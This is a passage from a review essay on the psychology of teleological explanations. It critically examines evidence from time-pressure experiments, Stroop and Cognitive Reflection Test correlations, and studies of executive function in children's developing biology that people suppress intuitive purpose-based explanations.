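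Alternatively, hurried people may accept statements on weaker grounds than they normally would. Log-odds suit this idea better, since many purpose-based statements are nearly convincing and people with a slightly lower standard would accept a lot of them. A change in standard large enough to raise acceptance of plainly false statements from 5% to 14% would raise acceptance of purpose-based statements to about 65%. On this view, the observed 55% is lower than expected, so there is no extra acceptance for inhibition to explain.

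A lower standard alone cannot explain the results, because it should have made people better at accepting true statements, and they became worse. People may have sometimes guessed and also lowered their standard. A rough calculation that fits both kinds of control in Study 1 predicts that hurried people would accept about 50% of purpose-based explanations. For Study 2, where acceptance rose from 39% to 60%, it predicts about 55%. This leaves about five percentage points unexplained in each study, which is within the margin of error. Guessing and a lower standard could therefore account for most of the increase, and perhaps all of it.

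Roberts and colleagues rely on a third measure, the standardised effect, which divides the difference between the hurried and unhurried groups by the variation within each group. This effect was larger for plainly false statements than for purposes in both Study 1 (1.03 against 0.79) and Study 2 (1.48 against 0.96). They conclude that hurry makes people accept falsehoods in general. They also conclude that researchers who take the increase as proof of a hidden belief in purposes would have to say that people secretly believe smokers smoke in order to get lung cancer.

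The figures do not fully support this conclusion. People varied much less on the controls than on the purpose-based explanations, partly because nearly everyone got nearly all the controls right and partly because the 80% rule removed those who did not. Dividing by that small variation gives a large standardised effect. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap in both studies. In Study 1, they ran from 0.49 to 1.09 for purpose-based explanations and from 0.72 to 1.34 for plainly false statements.

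Roberts and colleagues report that the two effects differ significantly, but the tests they describe appear to compare changes in percentage points, which were larger for purpose-based explanations. The studies show that the usual comparison cannot establish that these explanations are special, but they do not show that time pressure affects judgements of them less than judgements of other falsehoods.

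### Agreeing with whatever one reads

Roberts and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people under mental strain tend to say yes more often. They argue that this makes the usual control score misleading, because that score combines true and false statements. A hurried person who says "true" more readily will make more errors on false controls and fewer on true ones, so the average may hardly move. The unwarranted purpose-based explanations are all false, so every extra "true" counts as an error. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend comparing these explanations with false controls alone. In Study 2, hurry raised errors by 11 points on false controls and by 2 on true ones, as expected if hurried people tend to say yes.

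The false controls still differ from the purposes in more than one way. Most give absurd mechanical causes, such as pebbles being rounded because they are little. Others, such as "houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark", wrongly present a real effect as a purpose. These have the same structure as "earthworms tunnel underground in order to aerate the soil", and a hurried reader could accept either because part of it is true. Roberts and colleagues combined both kinds of false control in their analysis. Separate results for the false purposes could help distinguish an intuition about nature from hasty reading.

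A better experiment would compare unwarranted purpose-based explanations with tempting false statements that mention no purpose but that unhurried people accept about as often. Common misconceptions about physics might work. If both started at the same level and time pressure raised acceptance of the purpose-based explanations more, that increase would be larger on any scale used to measure acceptance. This would suggest that people are especially drawn to such explanations, but researchers would need further evidence that people normally inhibit that attraction.

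### The appeal of a good fit

An independent experiment found no evidence that time pressure affects judgements about purposes more than other judgements. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, gave the statements used with the physical scientists to 171 American adults recruited online. Seventy-seven had 4.2 seconds for each statement, and the others had no limit. Time pressure multiplied the odds of accepting an unwarranted purpose by about 1.67, but it also raised the error rate on the control statements from 10% to 20%. Liquin and Lombrozo compared the two effects using a log-odds model and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.76).

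The choice of scale matters less here. For a statement that people accept about half the time, as these participants did on average, multiplying the odds by 1.67 adds about 13 percentage points at most, not much more than the 10-point rise in errors on the controls. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest several reasons why their participants did worse on the controls than people in earlier studies. Their participants had less practice and no breaks, and online workers may rush to earn more. The experiment also didn't exclude people with less than 80% accuracy on the controls. If that exclusion rule hides much of the harm done by time pressure, the effect on controls should be larger without it.

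Liquin and Lombrozo also propose a different explanation of why unwarranted purposes are tempting: people judge a purpose-based explanation partly by how well the thing suits the purpose, which they call structure-function fit. Good fit is a sensible clue because it is often a sign of design or natural selection, but it can mislead. Noses are well suited to holding up glasses, although they did not evolve to do so. Participants rated the fit between particles colliding and the production of chemical reactions at 5.97 out of 7, although particles do not collide in order to produce reactions.

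The fit ratings predicted which purposes people accepted. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 in the hurried group and 2.1 in the unhurried group. If the suppression claim were right, and people with more time inhibited a quick intuition produced by good fit, fit should have mattered less in the unhurried group. Liquin and Lombrozo warn against reading too much into this difference, because hurried answers contain more random errors, which weaken any relationship. Judging fit might also take some effort. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people use extra time to set aside the appeal of a good fit.

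This account also explains why adults quickly reject bad purpose-based explanations, such as that animals grow ears because they need to smell things. If a general preference for purposes made every purpose automatically appealing, this explanation should be tempting too. People seem instead to be drawn to purposes that suit what they are explaining. They might still need inhibition to reject explanations based on those purposes, but they could also reject them by recalling the actual cause.

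### Whether rejecting a purpose takes longer

If people accept purposes by default and need an extra step to reject them, rejections should be slower than acceptances. Roberts and colleagues tested this with the unhurried groups. In Study 1, people took an average of 4.46 seconds to reject an unwarranted purpose and 4.35 to accept one. In Study 2, they took 4.81 seconds to reject and 4.90 to accept. Neither difference was statistically significant.

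The statements that people usually accept might have been harder to read, which could have hidden a real difference. Roberts and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only statements that between 40% and 60% of people had judged correctly. Acceptances were now slower than rejections by about a quarter of a second in Study 1 and a third of a second in Study 2, but again the differences were not significant. Further statistical tests favoured the conclusion that there was no difference.

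These results are evidence against a long struggle to reject a purpose, but they provide little evidence about a short one. People's response times varied so much that the margin of error on the main comparison was about 0.4 seconds in either direction. Shtulman and Young found that counterintuitive statements slowed people by only 0.12 seconds, though their statements were much shorter. Roberts and colleagues could easily have missed a delay of that size. Anyone who hesitated before accepting a purpose would also make acceptances slower, which would hide some of the extra time that others took to reject one.

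People with no time limit took more than four seconds on average to read and judge a purpose-based statement. Many of those limited to 3.2 seconds must therefore have had to read faster than normal or answer before they had fully understood the sentence. This raises a question about the limit, because the standard task cuts reading time as well as the time for inhibition after reading.

### Several intuitions at once

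Roberts and colleagues suggest that educated adults may have an intuitive sense of the scientific explanation as well as purpose-based intuitions. They draw on work on logical arguments by the psychologist Wim De Neys and others. People seem to notice quickly, and without much effort, both whether a conclusion is believable and whether it follows from the premises. Each can interfere with their judgement of the other, which would be surprising if people always judged believability quickly and logic slowly.

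Similarly, people who read "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" might think both of the benefit to animals and of oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis. If both ideas arise at once and are about equally strong, people should reject the statement as quickly as they accept it, and the response times are consistent with this. Time pressure should then not favour the purpose-based explanation, and a person who gave the scientific answer in three seconds might not have had to override a purpose-based one.

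This proposal fits the response times better than a simple default does, but it has to attribute the increase in acceptance under time pressure to guessing, yes-saying and lower standards. It is also hard to refute without an independent measure of how strong each intuition is, since differences in strength could explain either quick acceptance or quick rejection. Inhibition could still play a part when the intuition about purpose is the stronger one, for instance in people who know little about the subject.

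Roberts and colleagues propose an experiment without time pressure. Participants would first say which purposes they believe in, and later judge whether arguments are logically valid. Some invalid arguments would end with a purpose the participant had rejected. If participants had the same difficulty with these arguments that people usually have when logic conflicts with belief, it would suggest that they still find the purposes believable at some level. A separate measure of inhibition would be needed to test whether people who are better at holding back responses are also better at rejecting such purposes.

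## Whether adults with better inhibition reject more purpose-based explanations

The suppression claim also predicts that adults with weaker inhibition will accept more unwarranted purpose-based explanations. Kelemen and Rosset tested this in the second of their 2009 experiments, in which 109 students judged purpose-based statements and did a Stroop task. The average Stroop score, the extra time needed when a word's meaning and ink color clashed, was 262 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 407.

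Kelemen and Rosset used a regression, which estimates how well each of several measures predicts an outcome when the others are held constant. Students with larger Stroop scores, and so presumably weaker inhibition, accepted more of the statements that Kelemen and Rosset classed as implicit beliefs (standardised beta = 0.19, p < 0.05). Stroop scores did not predict acceptance of the explicit beliefs, which most students accepted at every speed. The suppression claim predicts this pattern, since people have no reason to inhibit something they openly believe.

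Knowledge of natural selection was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of −0.32. Students who understood it better accepted fewer purpose-based explanations. Stroop scores were unrelated to knowledge of science. Greater knowledge of science therefore does not explain why students with better inhibition rejected more of these explanations, which also supports the suppression claim.

### How large the relationship is

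A coefficient of 0.19 means that a student whose Stroop score was one standard deviation worse tended to accept 0.19 standard deviations more of the statements. Converting this to percentage points requires the standard deviation of acceptance, which was between 19 and 24 percentage points in each group in the two studies by Roberts and colleagues. If Kelemen and Rosset's students varied by a similar amount, say 21 points, that student would tend to accept about 4 percentage points more of the statements (0.19 × 21), or about one more in every 25.

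Stroop scores by themselves could account for 3.6% of the differences between students (the square of the coefficient, 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036), or nearer 3% if they overlapped somewhat with the other predictors. By the same steps, a difference of one standard deviation in knowledge of natural selection goes with a difference of about 7 percentage points in acceptance, and this knowledge accounts for up to 10% of the differences between students.

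Both estimates are imprecise. A simple correlation of 0.19 among 109 people has a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.37, and the interval for the regression coefficient is probably similar. The true relationship could be negligible or moderately strong. The sample is also too small to show that knowledge matters more than inhibition.

The Stroop scores look odd. Their standard deviation is much larger than their mean, so if they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the students would have been faster when the word and the ink color clashed. Few people are likely to be consistently faster in that condition. The alternative is that a few students had very large scores, which could have strongly influenced the result.

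### Cognitive reflection as a substitute

Most later studies of individual differences have used the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) instead of a Stroop task. Zemla, Steiner and Sloman (2016), in *Analytical Thinking Predicts Less Teleological Reasoning and Religious Belief*, gave a six-question version to American adults recruited online. With no time limit, the participants also judged the statements that Kelemen and two colleagues had given to physical scientists, including "bees frequent flowers in order to aid pollination". Among the 58 people who judged at least 80% of the control statements correctly, those with higher CRT scores accepted fewer unwarranted purpose-based explanations (r = −0.32).

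A second experiment, with 177 new participants after exclusions, produced the same correlation, so it was not a fluke of the first sample. Zemla and colleagues used only five unwarranted purposes, which they chose because responses to them had depended most on CRT scores in the first experiment. The correlation may therefore be smaller for purpose-based explanations in general.

Zemla and colleagues write that such results are hard to explain unless purposes have an intuitive appeal that more deliberate thinking can override. But skill with numbers may explain part of the correlation. In their first experiment, participants also answered six questions about percentages and probabilities, and their scores predicted acceptance of purpose-based explanations almost as well as the CRT did (r = −0.29). Scores on the two tests were closely related (r = 0.55). The published correlations imply that,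 among people equally good with numbers, the correlation between CRT scores and acceptance was only about −0.20, which is not statistically significant in a sample of 58.

Zemla and colleagues reply that numerical skill is unlikely to affect these judgements directly, because the statements contain no numbers. This is true, but numerical skill may reflect general reasoning ability or good schooling, either of which could help a person judge an explanation. People with more education accepted fewer purpose-based explanations in both experiments (r = −0.28 and −0.18).

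Religious belief explains less of the relationship. People with high CRT scores were less likely to believe in God, and believers accepted somewhat more purpose-based explanations, perhaps because they thought somebody had intended the purposes. But when belief in God is held constant, the published figures still imply a correlation of about −0.26 between CRT scores and acceptance in both experiments.

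### A failed test of how reflection might work

The second experiment also tested Zemla and colleagues' account of how reflective and intuitive thinkers differ. They proposed that intuitive thinkers pay little attention to the direction of cause and effect and so mistake a result for a reason. For example, an intuitive thinker might accept that bees visit flowers in order to pollinate them, when pollination is a result of the visits. On this account, a person could avoid the mistake by analysing the sentence, without inhibiting a belief that nature has purposes.

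The researchers measured attention to causal direction with a puzzle on which such attention is a disadvantage. Participants had to decide whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally likely, but many people choose the first because mothers pass eye colour to daughters. If reflective people think more about causal direction, they should make this mistake more often.

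Scores on six such puzzles had almost no correlation with CRT scores (−0.01) or with acceptance of purpose-based explanations (−0.08). Zemla and colleagues suggest that two tendencies may have cancelled out, since careful analysis helps with these puzzles while attention to causes hurts. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out their account.

Three other probability questions had no such trap. One asked whether it is more likely that a woman who has had a leading part in a musical can sing, or that a woman who can sing has had a leading part in a musical. People who did well on these questions had higher CRT scores (r = 0.26) and accepted slightly fewer purpose-based explanations (r = −0.16). This again suggests that general reasoning skill partly explains why people with higher CRT scores accept fewer of these explanations.

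### Rejecting purposes or rejecting falsehoods

If high scorers on the CRT are good at inhibiting purpose-based intuitions in particular, they should outperform low scorers by more on false purpose-based explanations than on other false statements. In the first experiment by Zemla and colleagues, CRT scores were not significantly related to accuracy on the control statements. But the experiment had only 20 controls, half of them true, and the analysis excluded everyone who had done badly on them, which left little variation in accuracy for CRT scores to predict.

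Roberts and colleagues collected much better data for this comparison at Macquarie University in Australia. Their correlations include the people they later excluded from the comparison of hurried and unhurried groups. Everyone took a seven-question CRT, and four of the questions needed little mathematics. In one, Emily's father has three daughters, the first two are named April and May, and participants had to name the third. Many people think of June before they notice that the answer is Emily.

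| Relationship with CRT score | Study 1 (273 people recruited online) | Study 2 (250 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting unwarranted purposes | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| Rejecting plainly false statements | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Accepting plainly true statements | 0.17 | 0.17 |

CRT scores predicted the rejection of plainly false statements about as well as they predicted the rejection of purpose-based explanations. Hardly anyone has an intuition that pebbles have rounded edges because they are little, so the "inhibition of intuitions" that Roberts and colleagues say the CRT score measures doesn't easily explain why people with low scores accepted such statements. They probably read carelessly, reasoned less well or had less interest in the task, any of which would also make them accept more purpose-based explanations.

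People with low CRT scores did slightly worse than others on the true statements, so a general habit of saying "true" cannot be the whole explanation. Such a habit would have made them do better than others on those statements.

The published correlations also let us estimate whether CRT scores are related to rejecting purpose-based explanations in particular, beyond rejecting false statements in general. People who were better at rejecting false statements accepted fewer purpose-based explanations, with correlations of −0.59 in Study 1 and −0.62 in Study 2. Among people equally good at rejecting false statements, the correlation between CRT scores and accepting purpose-based explanations falls from −0.41 to about −0.24 in Study 1 and from −0.22 to about −0.07 in Study 2. The remaining correlation is statistically significant in Study 1 but not in Study 2.

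This rough adjustment may be too small, because most people rejected nearly all the plainly false statements, which makes those statements a poor measure of how well someone deals with tempting ones. But 10 of the 35 false statements gave a false purpose, so holding accuracy on them constant may also remove part of the tendency that researchers want to measure. The Macquarie results are consistent with a modest relationship between reflection and purpose-based explanations in particular, though that relationship appeared in only one of two samples.

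If people need time to inhibit an intuition, CRT scores should predict acceptance better among people who judge at their own pace than among those who have 3.2 seconds. These data could test this further prediction of the suppression claim, but the published correlations combine the two groups.

It is also unclear why the CRT predicts other outcomes. *Reflection on cognitive reflection* compared the CRT with the Berlin Numeracy Test, whose questions do not have tempting wrong answers. The same traits largely accounted for performance on both tests and for their correlations with other measures. The paper concludes that the tempting answers are not why the CRT predicts other outcomes. If the same is true of judgements about purposes, the correlations of −0.22 to −0.41 are weak evidence about inhibition, and the Stroop result from 2009 is the only direct evidence.

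### Why the Stroop task ranks people poorly

In one large project, every laboratory that tried to replicate the slowing in the Stroop task succeeded. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains why such a dependable task may not be good at identifying who has better inhibition.

For a comparison between people, a score is reliable if the same people come out high or low each time they take the test. The usual measure divides the real variation between people by the total variation:

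reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

A task can measure each person precisely and still have low reliability if people differ very little. In the first study by Hedge and colleagues, for example, students' average response times on the arrow-based flanker task had a measurement error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of 0.74 when all the arrows agreed. The difference score had a smaller error of 15 milliseconds but a reliability of only 0.40.

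If changes between sessions are ignored, these figures imply that students differed by a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds in their plain response times and about 12 milliseconds in their difference scores. The reliabilities are then 40² ÷ (40² + 24²) = 0.74 and 12² ÷ (12² + 15²) = 0.39. Subtraction leaves only small differences between people, which the error can easily hide. The effect is easy to replicate because it is so similar from person to person, but this also makes it hard to rank people by it.

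Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of about 50 students twice, three weeks apart, with 720 Stroop trials each time. The reliability of the Stroop difference score was 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. For the flanker task it was 0.40 and 0.57. By the usual standards, 0.6 is good and 0.8 is excellent. A questionnaire about impulsive behaviour had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.89 in the same students. Most studies that add a Stroop task to other measures use far fewer than 720 trials, so their Stroop scores are likely to be even less reliable.

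Unreliable scores weaken correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction more than a century ago:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The coefficient of 0.19, if treated as a correlation, can be corrected for measurement error. The statements used at Macquarie had an internal consistency of 0.89. If Kelemen and Rosset's purpose-based statements were equally reliable, and their Stroop task had a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation would be 0.19 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.89), or about 0.26. With a Stroop reliability of 0.40, it would be about 0.32. Under these assumptions, inhibition might account for 7% to 10% of the differences between students, instead of 3% or 4%.

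This correction helps the suppression claim only if the original estimate was about right. It enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate, so the true figure could still be close to zero. Small studies with noisy measures also tend to overestimate the relationships they find, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance.

### Whether inhibition is a single ability

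Even a perfectly reliable Stroop score would be useful here only if it reflected a general ability to inhibit. One way to test this is to check whether people who do well on one inhibition task also do well on others.

In the students tested by Hedge and colleagues, the correlation between Stroop and flanker scores was only 0.14. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises it to 0.25, so one score still accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Stroop scores were also almost unrelated (−0.06) to scores on the stop-signal task, in which people must cancel a key press when they hear a tone. Stop-signal scores correlated well (0.52) with scores on a task in which people must not respond to one letter, so there may be a shared ability to stop an action. These results fit poorly with Diamond's statement that people who are good at resisting distraction are also good at stopping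 habitual actions.

*On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports that several other groups have also recently found low reliability, weak correlations between tasks, or both, especially for tasks meant to measure inhibition. Von Gunten, Bartholow and Martins (2020), in *Inhibition Tasks Are Not Associated with a Variety of Behaviours*, tested the common belief that people who do well on these tasks show more self-control in everyday life, and found no such association among college students. If a Stroop score does not predict behaviour that plainly involves self-control, a claim that it is related to judgements about purpose-based explanations needs strong evidence.

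Differences between people on inhibition tasks may come from something other than inhibition. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* analysed seven sets of data from Stroop, flanker and similar tasks, using a mathematical model to separate how people deal with conflicting information from their general processing speed and their strategy. Measures of dealing with conflict correlated below 0.05 between tasks, while measures of speed and strategy consistently correlated positively.

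This suggests a different reading of the 2009 result. A student who is slow in general is likely to have a larger Stroop score and will also understand less of a sentence that appears for only 3.2 seconds. Slow students could therefore have high Stroop scores and accept more purpose-based explanations even if all the students had equally good inhibition.

### What people with good Stroop scores are doing

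Supporters of the suppression claim usually treat inhibition as correcting a first answer. Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, tested whether people do this even in the Stroop task. Participants saw a colour word while keeping six digits in mind and had 750 milliseconds to name the ink colour. They then answered again with no time limit. If people succeed by correcting themselves, most of those who gave the right final answer should have started with the wrong one.

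The opposite happened. In the largest of the three studies, with 146 people, about two thirds of the correct final answers to clashing words had been correct the first time. Some of the early answers must have been lucky guesses, since there were only four colours. But in a deliberately strict analysis of another study, people still started with the right answer in about 43% of cases.

The participants in the largest study also solved reasoning problems twice, first in a hurry and then with time to think. When the tempting answer was wrong, 35% of their first answers were correct, compared with only 41% of their second answers. Voudouri and colleagues mention earlier research in which people with better Stroop performance gave fewer biased answers to such problems, and describe two possible reasons. These people may be better at correcting themselves, or their first answers may be better.

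A student with a good Stroop score might likewise notice a tempting purpose-based explanation and suppress it, or might think of the physical cause immediately. Kelemen and Rosset's regression would look the same in either case. The earlier findings also show a relationship between the Stroop task and problems about probability and logic, so the relationship is not specific to purpose-based explanations.

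Some defenders of the suppression claim may reply that inhibition can be fast and automatic, so a correct first answer is not evidence against their claim. That is possible, but fast inhibition would weaken the argument from time pressure. If people can inhibit a printed word in under 750 milliseconds while remembering six digits, a 3.2-second limit should not stop them from inhibiting a purpose-based explanation once they have read the sentence.

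### No replication with several tasks

Nobody appears to have used several inhibition tasks in a published replication of Kelemen and Rosset's comparison. The recent experiments on time pressure have measured things other than inhibition. Davenport and Coley, for example, tested whether people who are better at working out what others believe accept fewer unwarranted purposes. In 20 short stories, students had to distinguish what one character correctly believed from what that character knew about another's false belief. Their scores were unrelated to how many of these purposes they accepted.

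If the correlation between Stroop scores and acceptance really is 0.19, a replication would need about 215 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the original study's 109, the chance is about even. Researchers could also use several inhibition tasks and look for what the tasks have in common, but this may be very little if the correlations between them are as low as those Hedge and colleagues found.

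Better tasks are now available. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a modified flanker task and a task that combines the Stroop task with another conflict task. Both encourage people to process the conflicting information, and both gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*, developed three tests that take less than three minutes each and tried them on more than 600 people. The tests' average reliability from one session to the next was 0.67, about the same as the higher of the two figures Hedge and colleagues obtained with 720 Stroop trials.

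With such tests, researchers could measure inhibition alongside numerical skill, reading speed and knowledge of science, and have people judge both unwarranted purpose-based explanations and other false statements that are equally tempting. The suppression claim would gain support if people with weaker inhibition accepted more of the purpose-based explanations than people with stronger inhibition but the same skills and knowledge. If they also accepted more of the other false statements, inhibition might still matter, but by helping people reject false ideas in general.

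## Executive function in building a new theory of living things

The adults Kelemen and Rosset tested had learned whatever science they knew years earlier, and executive function might already have mattered then. It could help a child build a new theory, which psychologists call construction, or answer questions using a theory the child already has, which they call expression. The suppression claim is about expression, because it concerns people who have a scientific explanation and need inhibition to use it.

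Suppose a six-year-old girl says that the sun is alive and also does badly on a test of inhibition. Perhaps weak executive function has slowed her in forming the idea that living things grow and die, so she still thinks "alive" means "active". Or perhaps she has formed the idea, but the sun's warmth and movement make her think "yes", and she fails to hold that answer back. Either problem would lead to low scores on both tests, so researchers who tested a hundred such children would find a correlation whether the children had trouble constructing the idea or expressing it.

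### The theory that children build

Much of the research on this question concerns vitalist biology, a child's first theory of how the parts of the body keep a person alive. According to this theory, air, food and water supply a vital energy or substance that has to reach every part of the body. The stomach breaks food into tiny pieces, the heart pumps the blood that carries food and air around, and a person dies when the system breaks down. Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey (2014) write in *The Effect of Executive Function on Biological Reasoning in Young Children* that some children start to build this theory at four or five, and that on average it first appears at about six or seven.

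On this account, younger children identify life with animals and think of animals mainly as agents, things that act and make other things happen. This would explain why preschoolers often say that the sun and the wind are alive but plants are not. These children also do not distinguish "dead" from "inanimate". Carey's daughter, when she was almost four, thought it funny that statues are not alive but "you can still see them", because her grandfather was dead and she would never see him again. Carey explained that statues, tables and chairs were never alive and so cannot die. The girl agreed that it was funny, because tables and chairs are not alive either and people can still see them.

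Zaitchik and colleagues use this conversation to explain why construction might require executive function. The girl needed working memory to compare what she knew about statues with what she knew about her grandfather. To resolve the contradiction, she would have had to switch between two meanings of "not alive". Her mother's explanation did not help, because she did not understand death as the end of a body's life.

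Other researchers have found signs of vitalist biology somewhat earlier. In *Vitalistic causality in young children's naive biology* (2004), Inagaki and Hatano review experiments in which most preschoolers chose vitalist explanations as the most plausible. Choosing an explanation is easier than giving one, so children may have the beginnings of the theory before they can put it into words. If so, older children do better in interviews partly because they can better express what they know.

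### What the interviews measure

Zaitchik and colleagues gave children three interviews, about life, death and the body. The table shows one question from each interview and the kinds of answers the least and most advanced children gave.

| Interview | Sample question | Less advanced answer | More advanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | Is the sun alive? | Yes, because it keeps us warm | No, because it does not grow or have babies |
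| Death | Does a dead person pee? | Yes, dead people still need the bathroom | No, because they are just bones |
| Body parts | What is the heart for? | Love, and we would be lonely without one | Pumping blood so that food and air reach the whole body |

In the animism interview, children earned points for saying that only animals and plants are alive and for giving reasons such as birth, growth and death. Scores could range from −1 to 19, and a child who confused being alive with existing could score below zero.

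In the death interview, they earned points for saying that a dead body stops working and decays, that every living thing dies, and that death is permanent. They lost points for describing death as a different kind of life, such as sleeping underground. Scores could range from −12 to 10.

Children could earn up to 25 points on the body parts interview for linking organs to functions that keep a person alive and for showing that they understood how the organs work together. A child who says only that the heart is for beating has not yet connected the beating to anything else.

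### How strongly executive function predicts the answers

Zaitchik and colleagues tested 79 children aged five to seven, measuring their executive function with two computer games. In one, a child presses a button on the same side of the screen as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower. Either rule is easy by itself, but when hearts and flowers come in random order, the child has to remember both rules, switch between them and resist pressing the button nearest the picture. The other game is a flanker task with fish, whose colour determines whether the child should report the direction of the middle fish or of the others.

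The researchers combined the results of both games into one score. They also tested working memory by having the children repeat lists of colour words forwards and backwards, but the scores varied too little to be useful.

The correlation between executive function and the combined biology score was 0.52. Much of this was due to age, since older children tend to do better on both. After adjusting for age and vocabulary, Zaitchik and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.185 (p = 0.026). Executive function accounted for about 7% of the variation in biology scores that age and vocabulary did not explain.

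Zaitchik and colleagues call this estimate conservative because adjusting for age also removes some of the effect of executive function maturing. That is fair, but older children have also had more time to learn about bodies, so the unadjusted correlation is too high as a measure of what executive function contributes.

The researchers compared the three interviews to look for signs that executive function helps with expression. To say that the sun is not alive, a child may have to hold back the idea that active things are alive. Questions about death may require a child to choose between a religious and a biological way of thinking. But a child who is asked what lungs are for probably has no strong wrong answer to resist. So if executive function helps with expression, it should be less closely related to the body parts interview than to the other two.

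After adjustment for age and vocabulary, the correlations were 0.22 for animism, 0.23 for death and 0.12 for body parts. This is the expected order, but differences this small could easily arise by chance in a sample of 79. When Zaitchik and colleagues adjusted for age alone, the correlation was significantly higher for animism than for body parts. They conclude that executive function helps with expression and suspect that it also helps with construction, but acknowledge that they cannot settle this second point with their data.

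### Which executive functions matter

A later study tried to find out which abilities were responsible. Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues (2020), in *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, gave nearly the same interviews and games to 83 children aged five and six. They added several tests:

- For verbal fluency, children named as many animals as they could in a minute, and then as many foods. A child who runs out of farm animals does better by switching to pets or fish, so the researchers treat this as a test of set-shifting without a prompt.
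- For working memory, children counted the red circles on a series of screens and then repeated the totals in order.
- Pattern puzzles and picture analogies measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.
- Tests of vocabulary and general knowledge measured how many facts the children had picked up.

Knowledge was the best predictor of biology scores, with a coefficient of 0.43 when the analysis included all the measures. Verbal fluency came next (0.30), followed by the two computer games (0.20). The coefficients for working memory (−0.06) and fluid intelligence (−0.10) did not differ significantly from zero. Age and knowledge by themselves explained 30% of the differences in biology scores, and adding verbal fluency and the games raised this to 41%.

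Tardiff and colleagues conclude that set-shifting and inhibition have a special role in building vitalist biology. We cannot tell from the study whether inhibition itself has this role, which is the important question for the suppression claim. The games require both abilities, and the researchers deliberately did not try to separate them because the two may not yet be distinct at this age. The coefficient for the games was also only 0.16, and not quite significant, before the researchers added working memory and fluid intelligence to the analysis.

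The contrast with working memory is uncertain too. The published figures imply a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way for both coefficients. The true coefficient for the games could be close to zero, and working memory could have a small positive effect that a sample of 83 would miss.

Verbal fluency predicted biology scores better than the games did, but it doesn't measure executive function alone. Children who know many animals can name more of them, and they may also know more about living things. Adjusting for general knowledge should remove some of this overlap, but perhaps not all, because the knowledge test covered science, social studies and the humanities, with few questions about any one subject.

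### Evidence from teaching

Teaching experiments can measure how much children learn as well as how much they know. Bascandziev and colleagues published one on vitalist biology in 2018, which Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev had already described in *Theories of Development*. Eighty-two six-year-olds did the three interviews and answered questions about odd facts, such as where crickets have their ears (on their legs). They then had two lessons on how the organs work together to support movement, growth and health. The lessons included the answers to the questions about odd facts but never used the words "alive" or "dead".

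Afterwards, the children did better on all three interviews, including the ones about life and death. Their scores on the three were also much more closely correlated than before, which Carey and colleagues take as a sign that the children were forming a connected theory. Children with better executive function improved more in biology, even after adjustment for age and vocabulary, but they did not learn more of the odd facts. Vocabulary predicted how many of those facts a child learned, but not how much the child improved in biology.

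This is the best evidence that executive function contributes to construction. If children with good executive function had simply paid more attention in the lessons, they should have learned more of the odd facts as well. But all the children described had the lessons, so some of the improvement could have come from doing the interviews twice. The measure of executive function also combined the fish game with the two verbal fluency scores, so it provides little evidence about inhibition in particular.

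Expression could also explain part of the result. Suppose two children learn equally well from lessons teaching that living things have bodies that grow and need food. When they are asked again about the sun, one holds back the old answer and the other does not, so only the first child's score improves.

Carey and colleagues raise a similar objection to an experiment by Benson and others, who taught three-year-olds that people can have false beliefs. Children with better executive function gained more, but all their improvement came on the first of eight training stories. They may already have understood false beliefs and only needed help to show it.

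The opposite possibility, that executive function matters only for expression, is hard to reconcile with a study of adults with Williams syndrome. This genetic condition impairs reasoning but leaves language and memory for facts relatively intact. Johnson and Carey tested ten adults with the syndrome, who knew roughly as many facts about animals as typical 12-year-olds. None had a vitalist biology. One participant could discuss the funeral customs of the world's religions in detail but did not understand that death is the inevitable breakdown of the body.

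Some of the tests seemed to require very little executive function, so these adults probably lacked the theory and were not just failing to express it. People with Williams syndrome have weak executive function, but they also have other difficulties with reasoning, and Johnson and Carey did not investigate which of these problems was the cause.

Building theories might also strengthen executive function, which improves with practice. Carey and colleagues discuss evidence on this only from research on understanding other people's minds. In a study of 50 children, executive function at age four predicted this understanding at age five, but understanding at four did not predict executive function at five. Experiments that temporarily weaken executive function, such as those by Powell and Carey, test cause and effect more directly.

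### From living things to purposes

Children don't have to reject a purpose in any of these interviews. A child can know that the sun is not alive and still think that it shines to keep people warm. Beliefs about life and purpose may be related, because a child who sees the sun as an agent might think it has its own reasons for shining, and would stop thinking so on learning that it is not alive. But the purposes that children accept often have nothing to do with agency. In Kelemen's study, one possible answer was that rocks are pointy so that itchy animals can scratch themselves. Children can choose this answer without believing that rocks are alive or want anything.

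The body parts interview does include questions about purposes, and children earn credit for giving them. "Pumping blood so that food and air reach the whole body" is a purpose-based explanation, and so is the less advanced answer that the heart is for love. Children who learn vitalist biology replace a purpose that scientists reject with one they accept. They still explain the body by purposes, and probably do so more often as they learn what more organs are for.

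If executive function helps children build this theory, it should lead them to accept more purposes for body parts. If the suppression claim also holds for children, executive function should lead them to accept fewer purposes for rocks and rivers. A study that added up all the purposes children accepted could then miss both effects. For example, a child with weak executive function might accept seven of ten purposes for body parts and seven of ten for nonliving things, while a child with strong executive function might accept nine and five, which gives the same total of 14.

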